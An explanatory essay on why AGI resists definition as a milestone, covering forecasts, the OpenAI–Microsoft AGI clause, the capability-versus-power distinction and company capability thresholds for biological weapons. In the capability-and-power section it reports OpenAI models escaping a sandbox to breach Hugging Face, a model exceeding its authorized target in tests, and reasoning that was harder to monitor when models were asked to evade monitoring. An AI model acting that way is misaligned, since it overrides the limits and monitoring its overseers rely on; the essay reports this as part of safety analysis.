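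An employer who correctly forecasts a benchmark score can still overestimate how much usable code AI agents will produce. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. The changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

### RAND's advice

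Sarma and colleagues reviewed surveys, prediction markets, extrapolations and models based on computing power. The AGI dates from all of these methods had moved earlier, but no method has a record of settled AGI forecasts by which to judge it. They concluded that different definitions explain only some of the disagreement about dates. People in the same organization who look at the same data can still reach very different conclusions.

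Their main advice on defining the target is to separate three dates that people often run together:

- when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it
- when people use it widely in products and at work
- when it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries

An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot takes less effort than rebuilding a factory.

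Officials need forecasts of different dates depending on the policy they are setting. A dangerous ability can cause harm before many people have access to it, so Sarma and colleagues want security measures to depend on what systems can do. Education and employment policy can wait for measurable effects on the economy. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

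Sarma and colleagues also advise officials to choose observable events that would make them revise their plans. Their examples are AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. These are much better than "the arrival of AGI", but people could still disagree about whether they had happened. Claude Fable 5.2's work on Fermat's Last Theorem would have taken people far longer than several weeks, but it is debatable whether it counts as a software project and how much human direction "by itself" allows. "Half of AI research" could mean half of the tasks, half of the hours or half of the value, and AI might reach these thresholds years apart.

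The review itself is inconsistent about what is being predicted. It defines the "high-level machine intelligence" of the 2023 survey as machines outperforming people at every task, but elsewhere uses the same term for machines that do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar.

### When AI does the research

Some forecasters concentrate on one milestone because they expect it to lead to many others. For example, if AI could take over AI research, it might speed up its own improvement. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By their definition, this milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They were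 less confident about the broader milestone of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, and their estimates of the chance that it would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

The evidence that influenced them most came from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Measured on a logarithmic scale, that share of a doubling is a speedup of about 1.7 times (2<sup>0.8</sup>).

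That number was embarrassing for the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. They deserve credit for making a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong. But their new dates depend heavily on how they use the METR estimate. Extending the recent trend in automation at Anthropic gives late 2027, and extending what researchers report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the old model that match the 1.7 figure gives February 2027. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simpler, related model to predict 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

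Automated AI research is a narrower target than general intelligence, but it is still hard to score. Companies are unlikely to fire their researchers to settle a forecast, so someone would have to judge what they would prefer. Outsiders also can't see most of the evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

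The milestone could also arrive without the expected acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, forecasts the two separately. AI progress accelerates itself only if better AI supplies more research labor, the extra labor produces more research, and the research produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's assessment is strong evidence that better AI supplies more labor, but weaker evidence that the labor will be enough, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. He therefore became much more confident that AI would soon automate the research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

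A scenario that makes several predictions can look too slow by one measure and too fast by another. AI 2027, which Lifland and others published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within a few years. Lifland and colleagues interpret the METR assessment as showing that AI's effect on the pace of research is now five months ahead of the scenario. Naam, by contrast, found that the scenario's 80% time horizons were 111 and 114 times as long as those he calculated from OpenAI's and Google's records of messier everyday work. Anyone judging whether AI 2027 is on schedule therefore has to choose which of its predictions to check.

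### A measure tied to no task

A few forecasters would rather follow a general measure that does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist argued for *pretraining loss* in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and is taken before the later training that turns the model into an assistant. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is the same information on a different scale.

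OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If a model typically gave the right token a probability of 50%, a year at the old rate would raise that to about 51%, and a year at the new rate would raise it to about 58%.

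Loss has advantages for tracking progress. A lower loss on the same text is good evidence that a model has learned more of the patterns in it. Models can't get a perfect score on loss, whereas they have on many benchmarks. Researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

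An average over all tokens can't show which patterns those are. Suppose a model improves on only one token in a hundred, where its probability of being right rises from 10% to 90%. Its loss falls by 0.01 × ln(9), or 0.022, which is a year's progress at the old rate. A second model could lower its loss by the same amount by improving slightly on every token. If the rare tokens are the decisive steps in finding a security flaw, the first model may have gained a dangerous ability that the second hasn't.

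Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because o3 had far more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward success. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Someone tracking only loss would have missed most of the progress in those years.

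The recent acceleration has more than one explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from around March 2026 combined two years of delayed research. If so, the line is steep partly because a company was catching up, and extending it would overstate future progress. Mowshowitz reports a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. He doubts this, although OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of text was small. It would be difficult to compare OpenAI's results with those of other companies, because models that divide text into tokens differently get different losses.

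Other general measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own combined index, do not show the same break. In a note of December 5, METR hypothesized that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model can be much better at predicting text but gain less than expected from the long reasoning that most benchmarks now reward.

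To work out from a predicted loss whether a model will have a particular ability, a forecaster needs data on how well models with different losses have performed at it, and on how much later training improved their performance. No such data exist for an ability that models don't yet have. Commenting on OpenAI's chart, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. An official who knew next year's loss in advance would know that models were going to improve, but would still need to find out separately whether those models could break into a power station.

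## Whether general intelligence is a milestone

People who forecast a date for AGI usually assume that others will be able to recognize its arrival. In September 2026 two executives announced that it had arrived, and people argued about what the executives meant.

At the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, Axios reported. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept for the company's mission, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI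 "blurry". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree on, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

Three days after the release, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote online that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI used Nvidia's chips to train Astra. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had declared this twice before. In one of those declarations, in March, he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. His September post did not mention that test, and nobody had yet seen Astra create one.

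Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang obviously does, which is a good reason to ask him for evidence but doesn't make him wrong.

The critics did not share a standard either. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed ten very different tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. One task is to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and concludes that AGI is here but "barely competent". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales applied a different test, telling Information Age he was confident that someone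 would find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

The AGI Society, a research group, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The candidates include Turing's game, an employment test based on jobs that people do, and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to originate something its designers can't explain by how they built it.

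Astra did very well in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 but was less reliable at office work, scoring 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on a test of automating business tasks. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. A claim of full generality therefore lacks much of the evidence it needs, although these gaps don't show that Astra would fail.

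The society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the company's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra then formalized and verified it. So "OpenAI has reached AGI" and "Astra is AGI" need separate evidence, but Brockman switched between the two claims in his remarks.

### A word in a contract

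For several years, a lot of money depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. Willison (2026) collects the later versions of this arrangement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

OpenAI's website used to say that its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, as its charter defines it, and that any AGI system was excluded from Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the passage, which is absent from the current version of OpenAI's *Our structure*. Under those terms, OpenAI judged whether AGI had arrived and stood to gain if it had. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025).

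The companies also had a more concrete definition, which they did not publish. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum returns its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

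Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but they don't necessarily show how intelligent a system is. OpenAI would earn nothing from a brilliant system it gave away, and it might reach the target with a mediocre one that had a billion paying subscribers. The reported wording also referred to the *ability* to generate the money, so the two companies could still have disagreed about a system that had not yet earned it.

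The published terms then changed twice:

| Terms | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Original clause | OpenAI's board | Whether Microsoft's license covered a new system |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with an independent expert panel to verify its declaration | Microsoft's exclusive rights, the revenue share and some access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

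Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October, Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even if some of those models were AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The panel made a self-serving declaration of AGI harder, but the announcement gave the panel no public definition to apply. In a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) in February, the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed.

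Two months later, in April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's license would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, so it is an inference that the AGI clause has ended. Willison drew that inference the same day, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, also drew it. Brockman's answer to the reporter in September supports it.

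The two companies had good reason to find a workable test of AGI, and ample legal help. They tried using a board's judgment, a sum of money and a panel of experts before settling for calendar dates.

### An explosion without the bang

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in a 2025 essay on their site, AI Snake Oil, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not a milestone. OpenAI had just released o3, and several well-known commentators were calling it a kind of AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the label was reasonable, and that people could learn more from it about the term "AGI" than about o3.

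Kapoor and Narayanan compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion would leave no doubt that the builders had succeeded, and because it had immediate effects on the war and on relations between countries. They expect AGI to bring neither an unmistakable moment of success nor an immediate effect, though many people expect both. They trace the problem to how people define the term.

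Some definitions refer to a system's effects on the world. OpenAI's charter, for example, requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Kapoor and Narayanan care most about effects, so they find this kind of definition potentially very useful. But whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which society shouldn't and won't do. Laboratory tests of the system can't settle that. The effects become clear only after businesses have spent years adopting AI, which is too late for the definition to serve as a warning.

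The charter's threshold also changes as AI automates more work. If AI makes bookkeeping almost free, bookkeeping becomes a smaller share of economically valuable work, and people shift to jobs that AI does not yet do. AI could therefore automate one occupation after another without ever meeting that threshold.

Other definitions refer to a system's internals, such as whether it understands causes or plans as people do. Researchers can't easily observe these, so they test behavior instead, and then somebody builds a system that passes the test without the internals the test was meant to detect. Such a definition can also be too strict, because a system with superhuman strengths could transform an industry while lacking some of a toddler's understanding.

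The most common definitions of AGI refer to behavior in controlled settings, usually scores on benchmarks. These definitions are easy to check, but they encourage developers to optimize for the benchmark, and a system can meet them without being very useful. Kapoor and Narayanan imagined a perfected o3 that could always find the right web page and run any program it needed. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess engine. It would also meet some definitions of AGI, but it would probably still fail badly at many ordinary jobs.

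The reception of o3 showed that people don't reliably know AGI when they see it. Kapoor and Narayanan guessed that people disagreed because they had different fields in mind, such as online research, where the model nearly does the job, or booking travel, where no useful product exists yet.

They conclude that a declaration of AGI should not change anyone's plans. Past technologies such as electricity took decades to change the economy, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganize. The first country to build AGI would not gain a lasting advantage, because the knowledge spreads quickly and a lead of a few months matters little if adoption takes decades.

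Financial markets give this some support. Roytburg interviewed the economist Basil Halperin, who expects AGI to raise real (after-inflation) interest rates. By his rule of thumb, each percentage point of extra growth should add about a point, so real rates would be near 10% if investors expected 10% growth. Astra's release did not raise real rates much. Halperin also cited a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Investors evidently did not expect a sudden boom. They could be wrong, and a release that everybody expects should move prices only a little even if it is important.

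Kapoor and Narayanan went slightly too far when they wrote that a declaration would have no implications for businesses. Until the panel was introduced that October, OpenAI's board could in principle have ended Microsoft's rights by making one. But the two companies had created this consequence by contract, and they were able to remove it without changing any AI system.

Kapoor and Narayanan were least certain about AI that improves itself. If AI could speed up AI research without limit, there might be a sharp break after all, and a few months' lead could matter a lot. They doubted this would happen because research also needs computing power, money and data from the real world, but they admitted they could be wrong and called for early warning systems. They added that definitions of AGI would not help, since a system could meet one while being far from self-improvement, or the reverse. This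 is a good argument for watching AI research directly, as forecasters who look for a "superhuman AI researcher" already do.

### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan also think that arguments about catastrophic risk confuse capability with power. *Capability* is a system's capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. *Power* is its ability to change the environment, which depends on what people connect it to and let it do. Kapoor and Narayanan find both in a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels are capabilities, while ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people are powers that somebody has to grant.

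Suppose two hospitals use the same model. One has it draft prescriptions for a doctor to sign, and the other lets it send them straight to the pharmacy. Every capability test gives the same result for both hospitals, but a rare mistake is much more likely to reach a patient in the second.

This limits the capability framing as well as the intelligence framing. Krakovna wanted people to ask what a system can do, but even a complete answer would leave out what people allow it to do. An official assessing the second hospital needs to know which accounts the model can use, who checks its work and how quickly someone can stop it.

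However, capability is sometimes hard to separate from power. Evaluators give a model internet access to get its best performance, so they treat that access as part of what they are testing, but it also lets the model act on the world.

Kapoor and Narayanan infer that people need not lose control of AI at any level of capability, because people can keep refusing to let AI act without oversight. They expect businesses to want that oversight anyway, as makers of self-driving cars have, and want regulation to reinforce it where necessary.

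*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to a longer essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that intelligence has always gone together with the power to change one's environment. A common objection is that the most powerful people are not the smartest. The reply answers that powerful people depend on the intelligence of others, such as the physicists they hire. AI systems could likewise hire people and use other AIs, and their users will supply them with goals. But the example also gives some support to the opposing view, because the physicists worked for people less intelligent than they were, which is roughly the arrangement Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind for AI.

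The reply also disputes their claim that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. The claim is close to true by definition, because any improvement in the AI also improves the team. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person with a computer could beat the best computer alone. But by about 2013, according to the reply, the person had nothing to add, so the claim no longer meant much in chess.

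Kapoor and Narayanan accept the example of chess but attribute it to speed. In many other fields, they think, people already perform close to the limit set by chance. The reply cites protein structure prediction, where human methods had leveled off at around 40% accuracy, nowhere near such a limit, and AlphaFold reached about 90%. The reply is right that these limits are hard to know in advance. Still, a person who adds nothing to a chess program's moves can switch it off at any time. But that person can no longer tell a bad move from a good one, and an overseer needs that ability to know when to step in.

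An incident that emerged in July 2026 is a harder problem for the distinction between capability and power. OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated space for testing, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported. Nobody had decided to give the models access to those systems. Finding and exploiting a software flaw is a capability by Kapoor and Narayanan's definition, since it is a task with a clear standard of success. But a system that exploits a flaw also gains power, because it gets access to something new.

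They could answer that people built the sandbox and can build a better one, and that one breach is far from a permanent loss of control. They could also point to a later OpenAI test, informed by the incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the public product's safeguards, and the more capable Astra never did, according to OpenAI. So a model can become better at breaking into computers and less inclined to do it without authorization.

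But that result is from OpenAI's own test of one kind of situation. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's when it asked the models to evade monitoring, and oversight depends on monitoring. People decide how much power comes with most capabilities, but with hacking they decide only as long as the system can't get around their security.

### Already here, or useful from a distance

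Other writers think AI has already reached the milestone. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared that AGI had arrived, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas thinks that mastering language leads to many other abilities, and Musser adds that models can now use other programs for tasks they do poorly. Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors at UC San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* in early 2026 that current language models are AGI.

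The history of the term "AGI" partly supports this view. Researchers adopted it to distinguish general systems from ones that could only play chess or filter email, and a chatbot that can discuss tax law and write a sonnet is plainly not narrow in that sense. If AGI means only a system that isn't narrow, people who say it is still years away have raised the standard.

But the people who promoted the term wanted more than range. In *agi (disambiguation)*, on jasmi.news, Jasmine Sun quotes an early description by Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term. He asked for a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system didn't know about when it was created. Goertzel has now used Astra, and he told Musser that it is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer,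 thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first, and would learn much better than people do from far less reading.

Bach's complaint is about how efficiently models learn, so a model could answer every question and still not satisfy him. Goertzel's complaint is odder, because a system that could do everything he can do, only faster, would pass most definitions of general intelligence that use people as the standard. He may want more than human level, which he calls "an arbitrary point".

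People also disagree about whether models learn from experience. Kapoor and Narayanan considered it a shortcoming of o3 that it could not acquire a new skill without further training. Brockman told Stratechery that he does not care whether a model stores what it learns in its parameters or in written notes, as long as it adapts to what people need. He added that notes had worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. If notes count as learning, today's agents already meet part of Goertzel's old description.

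Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's use of the term "AGI" is defensible, but it makes AGI less useful as a milestone. If AGI arrived in 2023 or before, most people didn't notice, and governments and businesses couldn't tell from its arrival what to do. Kapoor and Narayanan believe nearly the same thing about AGI, regardless of when it arrives.

Another defense of the term accepts that it is vague. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has used the example of a road trip to argue that a term that is vague up close can still be useful from far away. On a drive from New York to Chicago, "Chicago" describes the destination well for the first ten hours, and the exact city limits don't matter, but near the end the driver needs an address.

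OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft used the phrase "pre-AGI technologies", which was clear enough at the time because everything OpenAI had was obviously pre-AGI. As the models improved, Microsoft needed to know exactly where its rights ended, and the phrase was no longer precise enough to settle that. Any law that depends on a term like this, including the proposed bans on superintelligence, has the same problem.

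The term can help people organize when AGI is a distant goal. Sun regards AGI as an ambition and a sign of group membership more than a technical goal, and Goertzel's early use of the term gave scattered researchers a book, a conference and a name for what they wanted. A government making a twenty-year plan might also reasonably say "in case AGI arrives" without choosing a definition.

Irving's comparison with driving to Chicago answers the objection that nobody can define AGI, but not Kapoor and Narayanan's objection. A driver who reaches Chicago can do things that were impossible in Ohio, whereas they doubt that anything in particular happens when AI crosses the AGI line, wherever someone draws it. Sun compares the idea of such a line to the belief that the climate has one tipping point. The climate has several regional tipping points that scientists can't locate exactly, and the damage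 spreads unevenly in the meantime.

She guessed that a company would declare AGI, people would argue online about whether it counted, regulators would look again, and the outside world would seem much the same the next day. This was fairly accurate, except that she expected the declaration to come from an upstart or perhaps a Chinese laboratory, and it came from OpenAI's president and its chip supplier.

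### The argument after another year of progress

By late 2026, AI had solved famous mathematical problems, and parts of Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay had begun to look dated. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they and Rishi Bommasani called AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also took seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this would lead to superintelligence. But they still expected the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

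The three see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's results from the same month are consistent with this. The best public models could finish very long software tasks but could not design an AI evaluation that METR's staff found useful.

If the gap is real, it strengthens the case against a single milestone. A model could pass every test that a computer can score and still be a poor judge of which research to pursue, so some people would call it AGI and others would call it a narrow tool. The gap would also help explain why Kapoor and Narayanan can accept astonishing results in mathematics without changing their minds about the economy, where much of the work is open-ended.

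It is less comforting about danger. An attacker finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, so cyberattacks are among the tasks at which AI is improving fastest. AI research might also turn out to be mostly verifiable, because a new model either scores better or doesn't. If so, progress could speed up sharply while AI remained mediocre at open-ended work. The 2025 essay allowed for this when it called for early warnings of self-improvement. This possibility became a larger part of the argument in the November essay.

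### Scoring the definitions

People may never agree on a definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 proposal by J. E. Aguilera Briones, starts from that assumption and assesses how well each definition could settle a public claim. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to words in politics and art that people keep disputing even when they agree on the facts, because the words express approval as well as describe.

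A definition such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much help and effort are allowed. Whoever specifies these largely decides whether a system qualifies. Aguilera Briones therefore scores definitions on five criteria for how well they can settle claims. He also audits who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may revise it. He thinks a safety standard written by the company it regulates is suspect, however good its technical content, and that the same is true of a definition of AGI.

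He applied the method to five families of definition, plus the position that nobody should give a yes-or-no answer. Then he took a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and asked which families would certify it:

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Certified |
| Place on a scale of levels, such as Google DeepMind's | Not certified |
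| Profile of mental abilities, such as the ten-domain definition | Not certified |
| Efficiency at learning skills, as in Chollet's work | Not certified |
| Economic value | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing labor |
| Nothing, because it rejects a yes-or-no answer | No verdict |

The phrase "well-educated adult" in the claim comes from the ten-domain definition. A listener may therefore assume that the claim meets that definition's demanding standard, but it meets only the looser standard of doing well on many tasks.

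The verdicts are based on sources from 2024 and 2025, so they don't cover Astra. At least one could change, because Aguilera Briones cited the low winning score in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest as evidence about learning efficiency, and later systems have far surpassed that score. He also chose the definitions, set the criteria and did the scoring himself. He acknowledges that other people need to apply the method independently to show whether they would get the same results.

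The audit is more useful than the five criteria because it works even on a claim too vague to score. Huang's post contained no definition, so the criteria can't be applied to it. The audit would still record that Huang sells AI chips and named nobody who could check his claim that AGI had arrived. The original Microsoft clause would also do badly in the audit, since OpenAI wrote the public definition, stood to gain from declaring AGI, and certified the result. The 2025 panel improved the certification but didn't make the definition any clearer.

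Aguilera Briones is concerned with governments and other institutions that have to use definitions written elsewhere, often by American AI companies. He wants them to be able to contest, certify and revise those definitions under public scrutiny. A government that does not want to set up a process for this could leave AGI out of its rules and refer to particular capabilities instead, but it would then have to decide who chooses the capabilities and who tests for them.

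## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

In the AI companies' own safety policies, the companies choose the capabilities and do most of the testing. The policies rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a company promises new safeguards. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. A company that uses a threshold goes through five steps:

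1. Name a harm, such as an epidemic that somebody starts on purpose.
2. Name the ability that would make the harm more likely, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon.
3. Decide how much of that ability is too much.
4. Test each new model for it.
5. Add safeguards if a model reaches the level, or if the tests can't rule out that it has.

Testers can rarely show that a model lacks a capability, so a company that waited for proof of danger might release a dangerous model because its tests were poor. If doubt is enough to trigger safeguards, poor tests lead to more protection.

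### One threshold at three companies

All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for concentrating on these weapons. A virus used in an attack could spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper materials and equipment have removed some practical obstacles.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain a weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing a new weapon requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar pair of levels, High and Critical. Google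 DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | Filters, access controls, monitoring for misuse, and security against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use |
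| OpenAI, High | People with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon | No release until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts developing a highly dangerous new weapon | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, critical level (2025 wording) | Groups with low to medium resources | Its most rigorous governance and safeguards |

Anthropic and OpenAI are concerned about fairly similar groups of people. DeepMind's 2025 wording refers to a group's resources instead of its training, and to additional expected harm on a severe scale. All three policies leave a lot to the company's judgment, because there is no unit for measuring "significantly" or "severe".

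Companies also need a baseline for measuring how much a model helps. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with the best AI models of 2023, while OpenAI's High level uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each model with the one before, find only a small improvement every time, and never conclude that a model had reached the threshold.

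### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It explained that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

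The rewrite changed less for biology than for some other risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic still promises to keep at least its existing protections at both weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But the company no longer lists the exact controls future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, and concedes that their ideas of a good argument may differ widely.

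In May, Anthropic reworded its higher weapons threshold to more closely match the danger it had in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only models that can substitute for scarce experts. A model that made an existing team of experts ten times as fast might not meet the threshold, because it would not replace anyone.

In April 2026, DeepMind revised its framework to add Tracked Capability Levels (Google DeepMind 2025, announcement updated later). One of them covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to avoid notice and to understand its own circumstances. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes these levels and a stricter security standard, but calls the new governance section thin and notes that the company still relies mainly on its own judgment.

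In August, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that it had mostly imagined in 2023.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, although the evidence that the model needed them was mixed. The company's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 included filters that block a narrow class of dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had begun preparing these safeguards before it had a model that needed them.

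The most direct evidence came from a *human-uplift trial*, an experiment that compares what people can do with and without a model. Anthropic recruited groups of 8 to 10 people and gave them up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

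| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, and a company that wanted to avoid the extra safeguards could have used that result to justify doing so. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This was sensible because the groups were so small. If the true averages were 20% and 60%, both well within the reported ranges, the ratio would be 3, which is above 2.8.

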